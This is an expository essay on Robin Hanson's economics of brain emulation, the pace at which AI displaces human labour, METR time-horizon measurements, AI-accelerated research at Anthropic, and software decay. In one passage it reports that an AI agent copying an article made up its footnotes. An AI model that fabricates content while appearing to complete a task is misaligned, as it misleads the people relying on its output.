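# Brain emulation and the economic pace at which AI substitutes for human labour

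## Emulated brains, ordinary AI and the question of pace

A brain emulation is a computer model of a particular human brain, accurate enough to respond to inputs as that brain would. Nobody has built one yet. If someone did, the model could in principle hold a conversation, learn a trade and do the job of the person it came from, and its owner could copy it like any other file. Economists and futurists have used the idea to ask how fast machines could replace human labour, and whether they would do it job by job or nearly all at once.

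Much of the economic work on that question comes from Robin D. Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who also spent nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA. He wrote an essay on "uploads" in 1994, a history of world economic growth in 1998, a growth model with intelligent machines in 2001, the book *The Age of Em* in 2016 and a study of automation in United States jobs in 2019. "Upload" is his older word for an emulation, and "em" is his short form.

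### Porting a brain

In a talk on *The Age of Em*, Hanson describes two ways to get a program from an old computer running on a new one. The first is to study the program, guess how it works and write a new program that works the same way. The second is to write an emulator, which is software that makes the new computer behave like the old one, so that the original program runs unchanged. Programmers call this second approach porting. It requires understanding the old machine but not the program, and understanding the machine is usually a much smaller job.

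*If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) applies the comparison to people. The "machine" here is the set of small parts that make up a brain, such as synapses, cells or clusters of cells. Researchers would need a good enough model of how each kind of part changes as signals reach it, and a scan of one person's brain showing which parts it has and how they connect. On a fast enough computer, the assembled model should then behave as the original does, even if its makers don't know how that brain stores a memory or plans a sentence.

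Hanson sets aside whether an em would be conscious or the same person as the original, because his economic argument depends only on how the em behaves. An employer who can persuade an em to do a job gets the work done either way.

Ordinary AI is machine intelligence that people write or train rather than copy from a scanned brain. In 1994 Hanson likened building it to rewriting a program from scratch, which fits the hand-written AI of that period better than it fits language models. The engineers who train a language model do not write out its skills line by line, and they cannot fully explain how it works. So ignorance of the inner workings no longer separates emulation from AI as clearly as it once did. The two still differ in where their skills come from. An em would begin with everything one working adult knows, including habits and knacks nobody ever wrote down.

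Ordinary AI is useful as soon as it does one thing well, so it can enter the economy one task at a time, whereas a nearly finished emulation may be useless. Hanson expects that most models that got some important detail wrong, such as how hormones regulate emotion, would go mad or attempt suicide. A model that got the details right could do most of what its original could do, which is why he foresees a "sharp transition" once good ems exist. But he thinks the first ems, with only crude hands and eyes, would suit work such as writing novels or doing mathematics, and that they would need better artificial bodies for other trades. Ems would also need time to learn jobs that their originals had never done.

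Hanson often writes "robot" for either kind of machine. In *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, Hanson (2012) uses the word to mean anything a factory can make that substitutes wholesale for most of what people do at work.

### Horses, carriages and cars

A machine substitutes for workers when it takes over their tasks, and complements them when it makes their output more valuable. Carriages complemented horses by letting one animal pull several passengers, but cars later replaced horses. Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001) reports that many computer and robotics researchers expected a similar sequence for human workers, with computers helping them first and replacing them later. Economists have known since at least 1821 that machines able to substitute directly for labour could transform wages and population. Hanson concedes, however, that machines since then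 seem mostly to have raised demand for skilled workers. The St. Louis Fed's *Will Robots Take Our Jobs?* (2018) gives the spreadsheet as an example of technology that complements labour.

The same machine can substitute for one worker and complement another. Software that takes over a law firm's filing replaces the filing clerk but helps the lawyer get more done in an hour. Cars took nearly the only job horses had, but people do many jobs, and someone who loses one to a machine can look for another that machines have made more valuable. Much of the dispute among economists is about how long this will remain possible.

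Whether a machine raises or lowers someone's wage depends on marginal product, the extra output from one more unit of an input. If hiring an eleventh baker earns a bakery an extra $200 a day after paying for flour, a baker's marginal product there is $200 a day, and in a competitive market the wage settles near that figure. An input's marginal product falls as it becomes more plentiful relative to the others. In Hanson's example, a worker with 1,000 machines produces little more than the same worker with 500. Factories can make machines much faster than people can be raised and trained, and Hanson regards the resulting shortage of people as a tight limit on growth today, one that machines able to replace workers would remove.

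Labour share is the fraction of income that workers receive. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Business Sector* (2026), computes it for a sector by dividing the compensation of workers by the value of the sector's output. The news site GDN Online puts the U.S. labour share at 52.9 percent for the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. At that share, about $53 of every $100 of output goes to wages and benefits.

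Doubling time is the time an economy takes to double its output. Hanson's 2001 paper uses a growth rate of 4.3 percent a year for the world economy without machine intelligence, which doubles output in about 16 years. Hanson estimates that farming economies took about a thousand years to double, and foraging economies about a quarter of a million.

### Three meanings of pace

People who ask how fast AI is moving may mean how fast machines are becoming more capable, how fast they are taking jobs, or how fast the economy is growing. Each is measured in different units, and evidence about one is often weak evidence about the others.

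Researchers measure the capability of machines by setting them tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures how long humans need for software tasks that a model completes half of the time, as *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) explains. Longer tasks indicate a more capable model. For most of the computer age, the price of computing power was also a simpler proxy for capability, and it fell steeply for some seventy years.

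Hanson (2016), in *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth*, writes that the raw abilities of computers improved exponentially over many orders of magnitude, while the rate at which machines displaced people from jobs stayed modest and roughly constant. Much of his thinking about pace starts from this contrast. Decades of price records support the claim about computing, but the claim about jobs had weaker support. When Hanson (2015) made the same claim in *How To Survive a Robot Uprising*, he also wrote that he would like to see a time series of past displacement rates. His claim was a broad impression of economic history, probably a correct one, for which he did not yet have the numbers.

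In August 2026 William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 against $240,000 from Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side wins if United States output per person, after inflation, grows by at least 15 percent in a single year by the end of 2033. His side breaks even on average if the chance of winning is one in five. An economy that kept growing at that rate would double its output per person about every five years. The bet depends only on output, so someone who expected machines to take a great many jobs by 2033 could still sensibly bet against MacAskill's side.

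AI could affect jobs and growth differently. A machine only slightly cheaper than the worker it replaces removes a job and adds almost nothing to output, while a machine that complements workers can add a lot to output without removing any jobs. Recent American figures show a mild version of the second case. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of a job-search company, reports preliminary official estimates that business output rose 1.7 percent in the second quarter of 2026, while hours worked rose only 0.3 percent. It lists early effects of AI as one possible cause, alongside other gains in efficiency and a better allocation of workers.

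### Pay as the yardstick

Hanson does not think demonstrations are a good way to judge how far machines have come. His 2015 article reviews *Rise of the Robots*, in which the software engineer Martin Ford warned of mass unemployment. Hanson thought that Ford's real evidence was a run of impressive machines, such as Google's self-driving cars and IBM's quiz-playing program Watson, and that several earlier generations had seen demonstrations that were just as big an advance on what came before. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an interview from September 2019, he again said that people in every AI boom since the 1930s have mainly pointed to demos. In the 1960s, some reasoned that a machine that could play chess could surely do anything. They had underestimated how many kinds of task there are and how much simplifying a task can help a demonstration.

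Hanson's alternative is to weight each task by what people pay to get it done, then compare the total that goes to humans with the total that goes to machines or their owners. By this measure, he judged in 2016 that humans were still far more valuable than robots, because they collected far more of the pay. If machines did nearly all the work, nearly all the pay would go to them or their owners. A program that beats radiologists in a trial affects the measure only when hospitals spend money on it that would otherwise have gone to radiologists.

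Hanson also bet on this view. According to his blog post *AI Boom Bet Offers*, he put up $1,200 against Chris Hallquist's $100 that the United States labour share, then about 58 percent, would not fall below 40 percent by 2025. He offered another bet, at 20 to 1, that computer and electronics hardware would not rise above 5 percent of the American economy by the same year, from 1.56 percent in 2012. He reasoned that better software should make people buy much more hardware to run it. Fortune (2026) reported a labour share of 53.8 percent in the third quarter of 2025, well above the 40 percent threshold. This result supports Hanson's view on displacement, but it is much weaker evidence about AI capability, which grew enormously over the same decade while the labour share fell by a few percentage points.

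The labour share is only a rough stand-in for the measure Hanson describes, because income that does not go to workers goes to the owners of land, buildings, patents and profitable firms as well as to the owners of machines. A fall in the share therefore does not by itself show that machines are replacing workers. The share had already dropped from 64 to 58 percent in the decade before the bet, and Hanson did not think automation was the main reason. GDN Online attributes the long decline to forces that include weaker unions and globalisation.

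Even a perfect record of who gets paid would leave out much of the work that machines have already taken over. ParrotRobot, a user of the online forum LessWrong, illustrates this with farming. More than half of the people in England once worked in agriculture, and far fewer do now, yet nobody would say that farm machines perform half of today's economically valuable work. As machines made food cheap, people spent their money on other things, and farming shrank as a share of the economy. Such a record shows only who does the work that people still pay for, which is arguably what matters for wages.

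This measure is also slow, since a new ability registers only once someone has bought it. Tests of capability register it at once, but they can signal automation too early. The research group Epoch AI argues that an OpenAI benchmark has fallen short as a leading indicator of automation, because the economic effects of AI remained muted. It explains that benchmarks must be quick to run and score automatically, which favours clean, self-contained tasks over the messy ones common in everyday work. A long gap between the two kinds of measure could mean that the tests overstate what AI can do, or that employers have yet to make full use of it.

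Why did computing power grow so fast for so long without speeding up the loss of jobs? How much of the delay comes from the cost of replacing old software, and does something similar protect the skills in people's brains? What would it take to emulate a brain, and could anyone do it before ordinary AI had taken most of the work? If factories could make workers, how far would wages fall, how fast could output grow, and what would limit that growth? Records of American jobs, wages and output since 1999, which cover the arrival of language models, allow at least a partial check on the answers.

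## Why fast growth in computing power can displace jobs slowly

In his 2016 essay, Hanson attributes the slow loss of jobs to the vast differences in how much computing power jobs need to be done adequately. Suppose that sorting punched cards takes one unit of computing power, reading handwriting takes a million, and running a kindergarten takes a trillion. If computing power doubles every two years, it takes about forty years to grow a millionfold, so computers would be able to read handwriting about forty years after they could sort cards, and to run a kindergarten about forty years after that.

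Hanson concludes that displacement may stay mild and fairly constant even if computing power grows by many more orders of magnitude. He did not measure how much computing each job needs, and he calls his explanation only plausible. But a model in his 2001 growth paper can be used to calculate how widely jobs would have to vary in the computing they need.

### The border job

The model places all types of job on a scale from 0 to 1, in order of increasing human advantage, a. The human advantage is how many times more productive a person is at a job than one unit of computer capital (a fixed amount of computing equipment).

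Employers use machines or people, whichever is cheaper for the same work. Suppose a unit of computer capital costs $10 an hour to use and a person earns $30 an hour. Where a is 2, two units can match one person for $20 an hour, so machines do the job. Where a is 10, matching one person would cost $100 an hour, so a person does it. The costs are equal at the border job, where a is 3. Machines do every job below the border, and people do those above it. Hanson uses b for the border job's position in the line, which is also the fraction of job types that machines do.

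The wage has to satisfy two conditions. At the border, an employer gains nothing by switching between a person and a machine, so:

wage = a × marginal product of a computer

The other condition comes from how the economy divides its income. In this model each type of job earns the same share of output. People do a fraction 1 − b of the jobs, so their total pay is proportional to 1 − b times output, and each person's wage is:

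wage = constant × (1 − b) × output per person

Investors keep buying computers until the marginal product of a computer just covers the interest on its price and the value it loses as newer ones get cheaper. If interest rates and the pace of price decline are steady, the marginal product therefore falls in step with the price. Setting the two expressions for the wage equal and taking logarithms gives the change over any period:

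growth in log output per person + fall in log computer price = rise in log a at the border − change in log (1 − b)

The left side represents what drives automation: computers get cheaper, and economic growth makes people more expensive to hire. The right side represents what slows it. The next jobs to be automated are ones where people have a bigger advantage over machines. Displaced workers also compete for the remaining jobs, which holds down their wages and makes them harder to undercut. As b rises, log (1 − b) falls, so subtracting its change makes the right side larger.

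### From a quarter of jobs to three quarters

In Hanson's example, machines go from doing 25 percent of job types to 75 percent, and the human advantage is three times as large at the 75 percent border as at the 25 percent border.

The rise in log a is ln 3, or about 1.10. The fraction of jobs that people do falls from 0.75 to 0.25, which is also a factor of three and adds another 1.10, for a total of 2.20. Computer prices that halve every two years contribute (ln 2)/2, or 0.347 a year, toward that total. Hanson assumes that output per person grows 22 percent a year, which contributes ln 1.22, or 0.199 a year. Together they contribute 0.546 a year, so the fall from 0.75 to 0.25 takes 2.20/0.546, or about four years.

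A check without logarithms gives the same answer. In four years, computer prices fall to a quarter and output per person grows about 2.2-fold. Four times 2.2 is roughly nine, which matches the product of the two factors of three.

In the model, the number of computers per person equals a × b/(1 − b), which rises 27-fold in those four years. Hanson assumes factories can make new machines instantly, so real factories would probably take longer.

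Growth of 22 percent a year is far outside ordinary experience. At 2 percent, output per person supplies only 0.020 a year, the total drops to 0.366, and the same shift takes six years. Slow growth therefore adds just two years, while a wider spread of human advantage adds decades:

| Human advantage at the 75% border, relative to the 25% border | Rise in log a | Total distance, with 1.10 for crowding | Years at 0.366 a year |
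|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.10 | 2.20 | 6 |
| 1,000 times | 6.91 | 8.01 | 22 |
| 1,000,000 times | 13.82 | 14.91 | 41 |

Each additional factor of ten in the spread adds a little over six years. In the millionfold case, machines take over about 1.2 percent of job types a year, while the price of computers falls more than a millionfold. Hanson's 2016 essay describes this pattern.

### Spread out or bunched together

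The pace stays steady only if computing power must grow by roughly the same factor to automate each further percent of jobs. If a large group of jobs all needed about the same amount of computing power, machines would take few jobs for a long time and then the whole group within a few years.

Even if Hanson's explanation is right about the past, it could therefore mislead about the future, because the jobs machines have already taken are weak evidence about whether the remaining ones are spread out or bunched together. The economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh later built growth models around how tasks are distributed.

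Slow displacement in the past would also have required the human advantage over machines to vary very widely between job types. Computing prices that halve every two years fall about 34-billion-fold in seventy years. If machines went from doing no jobs to doing a fifth of all job types in that time, while output per person grew 2 percent a year, the human advantage would have to be about a hundred billion times larger in the last of those job types to be automated than in the first.

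Jobs may differ that much, but expensive software could also explain part of the slow displacement, in which case the spread among jobs would be smaller. In another version of the 2001 model, each job takes both hardware and software, and only hardware gets cheaper quickly. If the two matter equally, halving the price of hardware cuts the cost of the machine's work by only 29 percent.

Hanson's paper also covers the opposite case, in which one general ability opens most jobs to machines at once. In his simplest model, computers are confined to a small part of the economy until they suddenly become equally able to take any human job. After that, only the crowding term slows displacement. With output per person growing 2 percent a year, machines' share of jobs would rise from a quarter to three quarters in about three years.

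A finished emulation would come close to this case. It would have the skills of the person it was copied from, so the human advantage over it would be about the same across many desk jobs. Language models are harder to place, because one model can draft a contract, debug a program and translate a letter, but it does some tasks much better than others.

### Task lengths

METR's series of task lengths is the best-known record of how fast language models are improving. METR pays skilled professionals, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, to do a set of tasks, and records how long their successful attempts take. It runs each AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as tasks take people longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* calls the task length at which that curve crosses 50 percent the model's time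 horizon. The horizon measures task difficulty in human working time, and a model that succeeds usually finishes several times faster than a person.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, a January 2026 revision, uses 228 tasks. It gives GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, a horizon of about four minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, has a horizon of 320 minutes, though anything from 170 to 729 minutes would fit the data. METR found that the horizon had doubled every 196 days on average since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. These figures depend on the choice of tasks. With its earlier set, METR had estimated a doubling time of 165 days since 2023.

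Models soon became too capable for the revised task set as well, and in May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November and used much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task that models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

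That is much faster than the two years in Hanson's example. If the jobs not yet automated differed only in task length, models improving at this rate would cover a thousandfold range in three years and a millionfold range in six. Hanson's model can represent better software as a fall in the human advantage at every job. If software halved that advantage every year, on top of the usual fall in hardware prices, the thousandfold case in the table would take under 8 years instead of 22.

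Task length is a poor measure for this purpose, however. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's 228 tasks and found that those taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are nearly equal in difficulty for AI. A model therefore progresses from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks much more easily than from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. The trend itself looks more reliable. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

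Differences between kinds of work matter more for jobs. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, the kind of spread Hanson's argument depends on. Epoch AI reported in February 2026 that horizons for tasks that involve operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than METR's headline figures. But they were doubling roughly twice a year, about the same rate as METR's, so screen work was only about three years behind. If machines improve only as fast as hardware gets cheaper, a hundredfold spread delays automation by more than a decade.

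Other kinds of work may be falling further behind. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's horizons with figures from real work inside two AI companies. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizon is 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolation implied. Some of the gap probably arises because the organisations choose and score their tasks differently. Still, METR finds that models do worse on messier tasks, and it likens the times it records for humans to those of a new hire, who lacks the background knowledge that most real work draws on.

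METR's November update included tasks that call for judgment, such as designing new tests of AI, which METR's researchers then scored. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, although they rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Developers can train a model through trial and error when a computer can check its answers, but this is harder when success is vague or takes months to confirm, as with choosing a research direction.

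### Faster progress at Anthropic

AI may also be speeding up its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines this using internal company data. Over eleven weeks, METR's staff studied Anthropic's test scores, computing use and headcount, and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

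The estimate is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. On the main measure, an index that combines scores on many benchmarks, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8), but the figure drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) points out that someone who looked only at public models could still see a single jump in an otherwise unchanged trend. Readers cannot check much of the case because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

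METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, does not explain it. This weakens Hanson's forecast, because a model whose software improves this quickly can take over the next job even if hardware prices have not fallen.

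So far, though, the evidence of acceleration comes from only a few kinds of work. In a separate study, Epoch AI found a speed-up concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check the answers, and warned that it may not extend to other tasks. If AI improves quickly at work that machines already do well and slowly at everything else, the differences among jobs will grow, and programmers could face rapid change while most other workers see little.

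The spread could narrow again if AI took over AI research and the resulting systems learned other work quickly. After METR's assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI will probably become good enough in 2027 that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. The forecast covers only one occupation, and how soon others would follow depends on how much of their work a better AI researcher could teach a machine to do.

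### Three tasks from one job

Epoch AI's February 2026 essay examines why AI may do well on tests without displacing workers. It criticises GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of realistic tasks from many occupations, on which GPT-5.2 had by then matched industry experts. Looking for a better guide, Epoch asked AI agents to do three pieces of work that its staff had already done, spending 30 to 60 minutes on each attempt.

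One task was to rebuild an interactive website for an economic model with more than forty parameters. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, produced a working site, but many of the site's predictions were wrong and some features were missing. Another task was to write an article from survey data. After two rounds of feedback with about forty comments, Claude's draft still had so many small errors that the author would rather have started again.

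The dullest task was copying a finished article from Google Docs to two websites, which takes a person about two hours. Claude struggled to copy and paste the text. OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas copied the main text to one site but made up the footnotes.

The essay gave AI an even chance of succeeding at the website task by late 2027, the copying task by mid-2028 and the article task by around the turn of 2029. These are one person's judgments about models that newer ones have since replaced, and the dates may prove too late. The essay predicted a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of 2026, but by November METR's estimate, based on new tasks, was about 40 hours, or a working week.

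The author finds writing an article easier than building the website, yet expects AI to manage the article about a year later than the website. How hard a job feels to a person is therefore a poor guide to its place in Hanson's line.

The author also doesn't expect to be out of work once AI can do all three. If Claude became better at preparing questions for Epoch's podcast, Epoch's staff would still have to follow the conversation and ask good follow-up questions during the recording. The author expects work to keep shifting like this for a surprisingly long time, and thinks people who reduce a job to one task and ask when AI will master it will usually predict the job's end too early.

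## Old software, code decay and the brain as inherited code

Cheaper hardware does little to speed up automation when software makes up much of the cost. Software stays expensive partly because its owner has to keep changing it after it first works, as laws, products and other programs change. Hanson thinks each round of changes tends to make further useful changes harder. He calls this rot, though a more neutral name is code decay.

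Hanson also regards the human brain as very old software, and thinks its inherited parts have largely escaped this decay. If he is right, the skills in people's heads could stay competitive long after computers become cheap, especially if someone finds a way to run them on computers.

### Why firms rewrite programs

A shop's ordering program might store one price for each product. When the shop starts giving discounts to members, a programmer adds an exception everywhere the program looks up a price. Later the shop begins selling abroad, and each of those places also has to handle currencies. After ten years of such additions, anyone who wants to change how prices work has to find all the exceptions, learn why they are there and check that they still work together. Writing a new program may take less effort.

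Suppose changes to a new program cost $100,000 in the first year and 20 percent more each year after that, while a replacement costs $500,000. A firm that replaces the program every five or six years pays an average of about $249,000 a year for the program and its changes. Replacing it every two years would cost $360,000 a year, and replacing it every ten years would cost about $310,000. So the firm saves money by keeping a decaying program for several years before replacing it.

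The more it costs to replace software, the longer it makes sense to wait. So organisations end up with legacy software, old software they keep because replacing it would cost more than keeping it. In the 2020s the US tax authority still kept individual taxpayers' accounts on a system from the 1960s.

The computer scientist Meir Lehman described the pattern in the 1970s, after studying how IBM's operating system OS/360 grew. Under two of Lehman's laws, a program in use must keep changing or become less satisfactory, and it grows more complex as it changes unless someone works to simplify it. Barry Boehm put maintenance at about 70 percent of the total cost of software. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) still cites that figure. Much of this spending pays for features that users want, though, so a high maintenance bill doesn't prove that code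 decays.

*Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) reviews earlier work on structural flaws such as circular dependencies, in which two parts of a program each rely on the other. Researchers found that in ordinary software these flaws persist, compound and are hard to remove. One of the studies covered 485 releases of 14 open-source systems.

The computer scientist Daniel Lemire, in *Would an artificial intelligence "grow old"?* (2015), accepts that software fails when its owners don't update it to keep up with changes around it, but he rejects Hanson's claim that the updates themselves do damage. Lemire argues that if Hanson were right, heavily developed software would age faster than software that people rarely touch, and he believes the opposite happens. Programmers have patched the web server Apache so heavily that its name plays on the word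 "patched". By 2015 more than 14,000 programmers had contributed to the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, and Lemire judged it thousands of times more flexible than the original. He thinks programmers often start from scratch because writing code is more fun than reading it.

Hanson replied in a 2016 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, *Why Does Software Rot?*, which distinguishes a system's content from its architecture. Content is whatever people can add or change without disturbing the rest. In the shop's program, a new product is content, while the assumption that each product has one price is architecture. The more content people fit to an architecture, the harder the architecture becomes to change. Hanson thinks Linux and Apache have lasted because their core designs suit stable problems. He also thinks programmers start new systems so often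 that self-indulgence can't be the only reason.

This reply accounts for both the programs that last and the ones that don't, perhaps too easily. Once a system has lasted, anyone can say that its architecture suited the problem, so the theory needs a way to spot a bad match in advance. Linux may also be less of a single old program than it looks. Ben Babcock, a reader of Lemire's blog, wondered how much of the original code survives, and compared it to the ship of Theseus, whose owners replaced it plank by plank. Programmers who replace a system one part at a time are also rewriting it.

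Lemire pointed out that if Hanson is right, it should be possible to measure a program's age. In a recent attempt, *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of a program's complexity is in its most complicated functions, which are named pieces of code that each do a particular job. As that share rises, more of the program depends on code that is hard to change safely. The share rose over time in 53 percent of the 473 open-source Python projects examined. This gives both Hanson and Lemire some support, because decay of this kind is common but nearly half of the projects avoided it.

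Hanson acknowledges in another post on Overcoming Bias that programmers who reorganise their code sometimes report having stopped its decay, mostly in small, simple systems, in stable settings or with extraordinary effort. But in an August 2025 interview, *Software Rot & the Economics of Code*, he argued that large codebases inevitably rot.

### Evolution without a blank file

Hanson uses "brain code" to mean the evolved and learned structures in a brain, viewed as software. His 2019 post *How Does Brain Code Differ?* compares it with the code people write. The comparison relies on two ways of keeping complicated code manageable. Abstraction replaces many similar pieces of code with one general piece, as when the shop's program uses a single price calculation everywhere. Modularity limits how much the pieces depend on one another, so a change to prices doesn't break deliveries.

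A programmer with a new task first looks for existing code that nearly does the job, and writes new code if there isn't any. Memory is cheap, so the size of the new code hardly matters. The programmer keeps it fairly separate from the rest of the system, which makes it modular. It is also loosely organised, because the programmer spends only limited time looking for the best structure, knowing that the program will probably decay before a longer search would be worth the effort.

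Evolution never separated the brain's software from its hardware, so every new ability needed room in brain tissue, which takes up space and uses a lot of energy. Evolution could grow a bigger brain, lose an old ability, or find a more compact way to represent what was already there. Hanson thinks the long search for compact representations produced code that is much better integrated and more abstract than anything programmers write, but also much more tangled.

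This would explain why brains cope fairly well with local damage, and why nobody can extract the part that does mental arithmetic and run it alone. It would also explain why people are inefficient at adding up a column of figures. People work through general problems step by step, and Hanson thinks the whole brain contributes a little to each step, which is wasteful for arithmetic but gives people great flexibility.

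People become less mentally flexible with age, which Hanson attributes partly to the same decay that makes old programs hard to change. He sees little sign of decay in the older, inherited systems that people use to learn. In the post on Overcoming Bias, he explains that generalist species have kept adapting for ages, probably because lineages that didn't devote substantial resources to preventing decay died out. Individual ems would still lose flexibility with age. He guesses that they would become fragile after a few centuries of subjective experience, and that copies of fresh scans of young people would then replace them.

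Much of this is conjecture, and Hanson wrote that he had looked for earlier analyses and found little. Lemire thinks brains are modular too, since a stroke can take away someone's sight without affecting the ability to walk. He also blames much of mental ageing on physical damage, which an em would not suffer. Scarce hardware does not by itself produce well-organised code. Programmers in the 1960s had very little memory and saved some of it by storing years as two digits, which their successors spent large sums correcting before 2000. If scarcity did improve brain code, the enormous time evolution had for trial and error must have mattered at least as much.

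Hanson expects brain code to do best at broad, stable tasks that require taking many other things into account. Artificial code should do better where the task is narrow, changes quickly or needs fast and precise communication. Its quick decay matters less in those cases because new circumstances would soon force a rewrite anyway. Within an organisation, brains would therefore tend to handle broad matters at the top, while artificial code handled the details lower down.

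Hanson makes an exception for tangled tasks, which have to be coordinated with many other tasks. A hospital ward clerk may be near the bottom of the hierarchy, but the job depends on doctors, porters, patients' families and the pharmacy. He expects brains to keep doing such work for longer, partly because each kind of code connects most easily with code of the same kind, so automating one task makes the tasks connected to it easier to automate.

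### When an old technology survives

People or ems could keep a large share of the work even if artificial code becomes better than brain code at most tasks. In a follow-up post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson asks why some old technologies nearly vanish while others last. Gravel still covers many roads, but asphalt carries the great majority of road traffic. Walking, by contrast, is still very common thousands of years after people began riding and over a century after the first cars.

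His rule compares the new technology's average advantage with how much that advantage varies from one use to another. Asphalt beats gravel by a similar margin on almost every busy road. A car is much better than walking for a ten-mile trip but much worse for getting from the kitchen to the bedroom. Variety within each technology also helps the old one survive, because some version of it is more likely to suit an unusual use.

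A simple calculation illustrates Hanson's rule, which he states only in words. Suppose the logarithm of the new technology's cost advantage follows a bell curve across uses. If its mean is one standard deviation above zero, the old technology is still cheaper in about 16 percent of uses. If the mean is two standard deviations above zero, the old technology is cheaper in only about 2 percent.

As hardware gets cheaper, the average advantage grows, but the average takes longer to reach two standard deviations when the advantage varies widely between uses. This variation therefore prolongs the final stage of automation as well as the earlier ones.

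Hanson argues that the shift of mental work from people to computers should be gradual, because the range of tasks is enormous and both people and computer systems vary a great deal. But human brains run on biological hardware that barely improves, which puts people at a disadvantage in every job. He thinks this disadvantage could grow large enough to push people out of nearly all jobs.

An em would remove the handicap, because it could run on the same hardware as other software. Suppose a program does a job for $20 that a person would do for $30. If an em with that person's skills could do it for $5, the em would take the job back from the program. Hanson expects many such reversals when ems become cheap, which is one reason he grew more confident that they will matter. The people whose brains were scanned would not get their old jobs back, and he expects ems to displace most human workers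 within a short period.

Ems might find it harder to win jobs back than this comparison of prices suggests. Hanson's point about connections between tasks counts against them, because by the time they arrive, firms will have rearranged much of the work around the programs that do it. An em would have to be cheap enough to cover the cost of changing the work back. His argument also depends on artificial software improving through many separate innovations rather than one invention that suddenly makes it better at almost everything.

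### Trained models and typed programs

Language models fit this division poorly. Hanson mentions only in passing that statistical analysis of large datasets generates a few parts of artificial code. Otherwise he has in mind code that people type, and he argues that it is modular because programmers try to imagine what each small piece will do, which is much easier when the pieces are separate.

Training a language model involves no such step. An automatic process adjusts billions of numbers until the model predicts its training text well, and the model uses the same numbers to store information and to calculate. Developers can't easily cut out one skill and run it alone. A model of a given size also has limited room, so a lot of information has to be stored compactly. In these ways, a trained model looks more like Hanson's description of a brain than his description of a program.

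In other respects language models resemble ordinary software. They run on fast digital hardware, and their owners can copy them exactly. They are perhaps best described as a third kind of code, organised somewhat like a brain and as easy to copy and run as a program.

It isn't clear whether trained models decay. In his post on adaptive systems, Hanson says that machine-learning systems trained in one domain usually have a harder time learning quite different ones. A reader argued in the comments on Overcoming Bias that neural networks, unlike human-written software, do not seem to rot. Developers can partly avoid the problem by training new models, which is a kind of rewrite.

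Hanson forecast that brains would keep the broad, tangled jobs because artificial code was poorly integrated, but that reason applies much less to language models. The survival rule also looks less favourable to brains than it did in 2019. Hanson observed that technologies which dominate strongly tend to share some simple essential feature and to come from one or a few key innovations. Language models come closer to that description than the mixed collection of programs he was comparing with brains. However, current models still do worse on messy tasks that need a lot of background knowledge, which are roughly the tasks he expected brains to keep.

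### Code that machines write

Hanson predicted that "code-cubed", his term for code that artificial code writes, would be "even more modular, less well organized", and quicker to rot than code that people write. Researchers can now test this prediction. In 2019 the examples of such code were mechanical, like the output of a compiler, which turns a programmer's source code into machine instructions. When the source changes, programmers run the compiler again rather than edit its old output. One reader of the post said programmers treat code generated from a database's layout the same way.

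He reasoned that a loosely integrated writer should produce loosely integrated code, and that a fast writer with plenty of empty memory should tend to add new code rather than reorganise the old. The second reason applies to language models, though the first may not.

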